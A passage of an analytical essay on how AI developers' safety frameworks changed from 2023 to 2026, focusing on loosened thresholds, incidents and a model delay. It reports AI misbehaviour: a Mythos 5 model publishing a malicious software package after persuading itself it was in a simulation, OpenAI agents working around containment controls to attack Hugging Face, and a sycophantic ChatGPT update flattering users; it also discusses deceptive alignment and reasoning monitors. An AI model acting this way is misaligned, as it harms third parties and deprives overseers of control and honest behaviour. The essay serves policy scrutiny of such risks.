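| May 2026, Anthropic 3.3 | Narrows the threshold for novel weapons | Closer match to the threat | Capability evidence | 3 months after 3.0 |
| Jul 2026, Anthropic 3.4 | Narrows the AI research threshold | Hard to define | Failed measurement | 3 months after 3.1 |
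| Aug 2026, OpenAI | Extends safeguards to internal training and testing | The Hugging Face break-in | Incident | 2–3 months |
| Aug 2026, Anthropic Risk Report | Raises the misalignment rating, adds contractors' platforms as a route | Incidents and uncertainty | Incident | 4 months for the rating, 15 for the platforms |
| Nov 2026, Anthropic | Delays training its next model | More time for safeguards | Incidents, criticism | 4 months |
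| Dec 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI | Add safeguards against new attacks on cryptography | Their models found weaknesses | Capability evidence | Undisclosed |

Most of the changes that tightened a rule and placed a real burden on the company came after an incident. Companies also added risks to their threat models without an incident, but mostly for abilities that their AI models did not yet have, so they had to change little in response. They tended to loosen rules when a model was getting close to a threshold or when they had trouble measuring whether it had crossed one.

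### Anthropic from 2023 to 2025

When Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. Anthropic (2026) describes that policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a specified capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The policy set out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later.

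Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in October 2024, changed its threat model in two ways. The first policy had treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic now thought the level of ability it had originally chosen did not justify those safeguards, so a model that reached that level would only prompt more testing. The company also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, because such models could bring advances faster than anyone could assess them. It explained both changes but published no measurements to support them.

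Other changes in version 2.0 look more like housekeeping after missed requirements. In its notes on each update, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short of the first policy:

- It finished a round of tests three days late. The new policy doubled the interval to six months.
- It replaced an autonomy test without updating the policy. The new policy removed the ambiguity about whether it had to.
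- It had not designed one set of tests to show a required safety margin, a sixfold gap in scale between the tested model and the threshold. The new policy dropped the number.
- It had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company began tracking these gaps.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule it had failed to meet. Silicon Valley Bank similarly changed the assumptions behind tests it had failed. The comparison is a bit harsh, because Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself, three days is trivial, and nobody knew how to calculate the safety margin reliably, so keeping it would not have made anyone safer.

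The May 2025 change is harder to defend. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work. It already didn't require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. On 14 May, version 2.2 widened that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic launched its first model under ASL-3 eight days later.

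Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which reprints the reasons for each change to the policy, explains why the company became less concerned about model theft. The feared harm from biological misuse involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a *universal jailbreak*, a prompt that defeats the safeguards in general, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. For models that automate research, the danger was sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

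This argument rightly compares residual risks. But having few potential thieves reduces only the number of attempts, and a single successful theft could cause a very large loss by putting a copy of the model beyond all of the company's later controls. Of all the changes before 2026, this one looks most like a matter of convenience, because Anthropic cited no new observation and made the argument only when the standard was about to apply. As far as outsiders can tell, it could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it last revised the standard.

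### A judgment that rested on 16 people

In early 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to write an "affirmative case" once a model could do the whole job of one of its entry-level researchers working remotely. This document would identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6, then its leading model, had not crossed this threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

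METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how subjective Anthropic's assessment of this risk was. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

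The results would have looked the same whether every respondent had thought the chance was 1% or 40%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a number.

Five of the 16 employees surveyed initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's statement that no participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold was inaccurate. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but following up only with people whose answers imply high risk can only lower the number of such answers. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that the company would use it to decide whether stricter safeguards applied.

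METR doubts that people can accurately judge how much AI tools speed up their work, even in a neutral survey. In its 2025 trial with experienced programmers, participants estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't mean people have become better at estimating their effect.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. But it thought Anthropic's published evidence was inadequate. It also objected to the reasoning, because even without full automation, AI could speed up progress dramatically by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

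METR (2026) published the review on 8 May, ten weeks after the report. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold on 24 February, two weeks after acknowledging that it had become hard to rule out. Version 3.0 kept only a much higher threshold, a model able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. It also dropped the requirement to write an affirmative case.

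Anthropic avoided little work in the short term by dropping the requirement for an affirmative case, although a skeptic would expect a company about to fail its own test to do the same. When it launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic had already committed to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. That report covered much of what an affirmative case would have required. Dropping the requirement did, however, remove an obligation that would have applied to later models.

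Anthropic gave three broader reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, especially for biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Third, the higher levels might require security that no company could build alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

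Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A later rewrite removed that commitment. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if it paused while less careful developers continued. It moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own.

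Williams and Freund assess the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, though the views are their own. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Pausing would have been a costly signal that the company took the danger seriously. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report and then justifying going ahead would not have the same effect.

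Williams and Freund became more positive on closer reading. The old commitment had always contained an escape clause. The first version allowed looser safeguards only in an extreme emergency, and the second extended this to any case where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund would rather have a company admit this than maintain a promise it won't follow. They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold might force a pause, so the people deciding had a reason not to declare it.

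That argument is persuasive. Removing the penalty makes an honest declaration easier, but it also means that less happens after one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They argue that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to push harder for regulation than Anthropic had by then.

Version 3.0 also changed the list of dangers, adding sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, including the training of their successors, and removing radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals and suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. A threat model is most useful when readers can see why a risk was removed. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, only an ability that the company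 was actively assessing, but within five months Anthropic's most embarrassing incidents involved hacking.

### Narrower thresholds for AI research and weapons

Anthropic has redefined its AI research threshold twice since the rewrite. After readers pointed out an ambiguity, it specified in version 3.1 that AI would have to double the rate of progress in AI's overall abilities to meet the threshold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because progress also depends on computing power and time for experiments.

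Progress multiplies from year to year, so doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Version 3.4, in July 2026, added that the threshold is not crossed if AI's help only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. For example, suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from 9 times to 3 times without AI's help, but AI doubles the rate of progress. Two years of threefold gains then fit into one year, so the yearly gain stays at 9 times and the threshold is not crossed.

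| Situation | Gain without AI's help | Gain with AI's help | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 9× | 81× | Yes |
| Slowdown from other causes | 3× | 9× | No |

AI does equally well in both rows. Anthropic treats them differently because it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady overall rate gives some reason to expect the trend to continue. That is reasonable as long as the slowdown lasts. If the slowdown came from, say, a chip shortage that then ended, progress could jump from 9 times to 81 times a year without any improvement in the models. A company that tracked the second column separately would have some warning.

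In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a doubling is only a possible early warning. Anthropic most fears a thousandfold to ten-billionfold gain within a year.

Anthropic changed its weapons threshold in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people develop novel chemical or biological weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. To meet the new threshold, a model must be good enough that a well-funded team could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists for the whole process, from design to release.

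In August, Anthropic reported that its models may give significant help to the relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. A model that might well have crossed the old threshold therefore falls short of the new one, the clearest case in the record of a threshold moving beyond a model's capabilities. The published changelog lists no finding that prompted the change.

The new wording has some merit. Almost any useful reference tool "helps" a weapons program, whereas evaluators can at least compare a model with a human specialist. thezvi considers substitution a sensible main concern but worries about looking only at that path. A group with most of the expertise it needs might lack one skill, which a model could supply without being able to replace anyone.

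thezvi no longer expects AI companies to follow such thresholds literally. He predicts that they will reword a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and will act cautiously when a model seems dangerous even if it hasn't crossed one. He thinks their recent decisions about releases have mostly been good. His objection is that commitments made in advance were supposed to hold when people are in a hurry and full of reasons for an exception.

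### What changed in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by *misalignment* in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them. Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It maintained that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty.

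Anthropic made some of those disclosures itself. The office of US Rep. Casar pointed out in a follow-up letter that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. In another incident, the Mythos 5 model recognized that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but it convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published the package.

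Anthropic began searching its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and revised the rating within about three weeks. Nearly all of the delay came before the search, which OpenAI's disclosure prompted. This is a good reason for companies to share near misses, and it suggests that Anthropic's own detection was weak at the time. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents. It had also asked outside organizations that test its models with weaker cyber safeguards to commit to a set of precautions.

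The rating is hard to interpret because "very low" and "low" have no strict definitions. thezvi also points out that the overall rating could not have stayed at "very low" anyway, because Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately caused misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. He would lean toward "medium".

Anthropic also gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and messages and asked it to review the draft. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model judged the misalignment section largely faithful but found part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also reported that senior people had disagreed about raising the rating. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. It deserves credit for doing so, but a Claude model is a questionable choice of independent reviewer for a report on whether Claude models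 can be trusted.

The report also covers "Model 2", an internal model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

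The remaining measures differ on how much Model 2 improved. It gained about 1.5 points on Anthropic's general capability index, with wide error bars, which thezvi equates to roughly a month of progress. On a test that asks models to find the causes of real problems from Anthropic's own research, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. The test left out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which puts that model at a disadvantage and means the scores understate what all the models can do on ordinary work.

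Once AI models have outgrown a test, their scores stay at the maximum however much more capable they become, and a company that looks only for a change in scores will conclude that nothing has changed. Anthropic recognized this and rightly lowered its confidence, but lower confidence is a weak basis for deciding when to stop.

The most serious disclosure concerned biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, software that blocks harmful requests and answers, to keep its models from helping anyone build such weapons. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with this protection, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors screened these people, but Anthropic wrote that many vendors' screening could not have stopped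 even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no logs to show that the blocking was off. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not include the contractors' platforms as a possible source of risk. The company has since raised its February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low".

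This gap also weakens the reasoning behind the 2025 insider exclusion. Anthropic had correctly identified the danger as large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and argued that a jailbreak was the most likely way for this to happen. Within days of the exclusion, tens of thousands of people had an unguarded model without jailbreaking or stealing anything, through a route that Anthropic had opened itself and overlooked.

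To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, scan every message the contractors sent.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | Staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| From deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Others | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

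That is probably right, but the sampling leaves some doubt. Finding nothing bad in 30 of the 378 transcripts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as about 34 bad ones among the rest. The 378 also matter more than they seem to, because Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have been hired to test safeguards, and someone in that job could ask about weapons all day without looking suspicious. Reading all 378 would have taken little effort compared with scanning 133 million exchanges.

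Anthropic concluded more broadly that other gaps of this kind are now more likely to exist. Its report gives another example, in which filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving AI out of training data were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing.

### OpenAI and the risks it named

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomous models. OpenAI also promised to keep looking for catastrophic risks that nobody had identified yet, whereas most frameworks only describe how to measure risks they already list.

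Outsiders cannot easily tell what the search produced. The most likely result is a set of "research categories" that OpenAI added in April 2025 for dangers it wanted to study but did not yet consider ready for formal thresholds: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks.

At least two of the five research categories look prescient. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents worked around the controls meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, 15 months after the company had listed undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy as possible sources of severe harm. But a research category has no threshold, so it doesn't require anyone to act when a model improves. Cybersecurity, by contrast, was a tracked category with thresholds. In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra,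 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Two examples don't prove much, and the Hugging Face attack had already made everyone more cautious about hacking. Still, they suggest that listing a risk changes a developer's behavior less than setting a threshold that requires action.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed persuasion from its tracked risks. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Under the new criteria, a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. A slow shift in public opinion would be unlikely to meet the last criterion.

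The criteria are sensible enough for deciding where to impose strict thresholds, but the timing invites suspicion. OpenAI had rated several models "medium" for persuasion since August 2024, and a "high" rating would have blocked release under the old framework. It launched its next major models, o3 and o4-mini, the day after the new framework came out. OpenAI published no finding that persuasion had become less dangerous. The new framework also let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, much like Anthropic's escape clause.

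Ten days after removing persuasion, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a post-mortem on 2 May.

The post-mortem is useful because OpenAI explained how each check had failed. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The new model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the test and trial results. It later called this the wrong decision.

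User ratings were a particularly bad check here because people tend to like flattery. If 60% of users prefer the flattering model, a larger trial would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. The testers' unease was weaker statistical evidence, but it was not biased toward flattery.

Within a week of the withdrawal, OpenAI changed its launch rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release even when its metrics looked good. It also recognized that asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had become much more common over the past year, and decided to treat this use as a more important part of its safety work. In this case, the risk moved because ordinary users changed their habits. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025, almost six months after the withdrawal.

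Keeping persuasion in OpenAI's framework would probably not have prevented the problems with the sycophantic model, because the persuasion tests measured how well a model could argue people into a view, and this model agreed with views people already had.

The August 2026 safeguards, which require monitoring during OpenAI's internal training and testing, also followed an incident. They correct an assumption in most early frameworks that the main danger begins when a company gives outsiders access to a model. This revision required pausing and slowing work, and OpenAI published the failures that led to it, so it passes both tests better than the removal of persuasion does.

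### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind has mostly added risks to its framework. The first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set thresholds for autonomy, biological threats, cyberattack and AI research. In February 2025 Google added *deceptive alignment*, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate. It planned to test whether models can reason well enough to do this, and then to rely on automated monitoring of their written reasoning. Google acknowledged that monitoring might not be enough once a model could scheme in ways its written reasoning did not reveal, and said it was still researching what to do then.

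In September 2025, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. It said the threshold built on its research into how AI manipulates people.

Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed its category for a closely related danger. The two companies had access to much the same public evidence, so the evidence can't have settled the matter. They differed over what a framework is for. OpenAI wanted a short list of sudden or irreversible harms that it could measure, while Google was willing to include one that is slower and harder to measure. Planners can defend either choice, but readers would be wrong to treat either framework as a ranking of dangers.

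Google's additions followed research, and no public failure forced Google to make them. They also required little of Google as long as its models stayed below the new thresholds. The framework will be better tested when a threshold would block the release of a finished model.

### A delayed model and a weakness in cryptography

On 18 November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The critics think Anthropic gave up the commitment because keeping it would have meant falling behind.

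Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to the company's next model. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic moved the start of the model's main training from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) adds that Anthropic postponed some product launches. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

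No rule required the six-week delay. Since April, Anthropic's policy had stated that the company could pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate, so the delay was consistent with the policy but had little to do with it. The delay is evidence against the critics' claim that Anthropic would never slow down alone. It is also some evidence against Anthropic's own case for rewriting the policy, since the company could delay for six weeks without any matching promise from competitors.

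It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. If investors reward a delay of this size, it is weak evidence of sacrifice. The announcement also came after months of incidents and amid public criticism, and an outsider can't separate the influence of the two. A pause that continued past January because Anthropic had missed a stated safety goal would be more convincing evidence, particularly if a competitor released a stronger model in the meantime.

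On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027, restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

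Two developers changed their controls because of what their models could do, before any attack was reported. Outsiders can't yet check how serious the weaknesses are, but withholding the details is hard to fault while the affected algorithms are still in use. OpenAI can assess such a discovery under its framework's cybersecurity category. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, so the company had none to apply when it responded to one of the most consequential abilities its models had shown.
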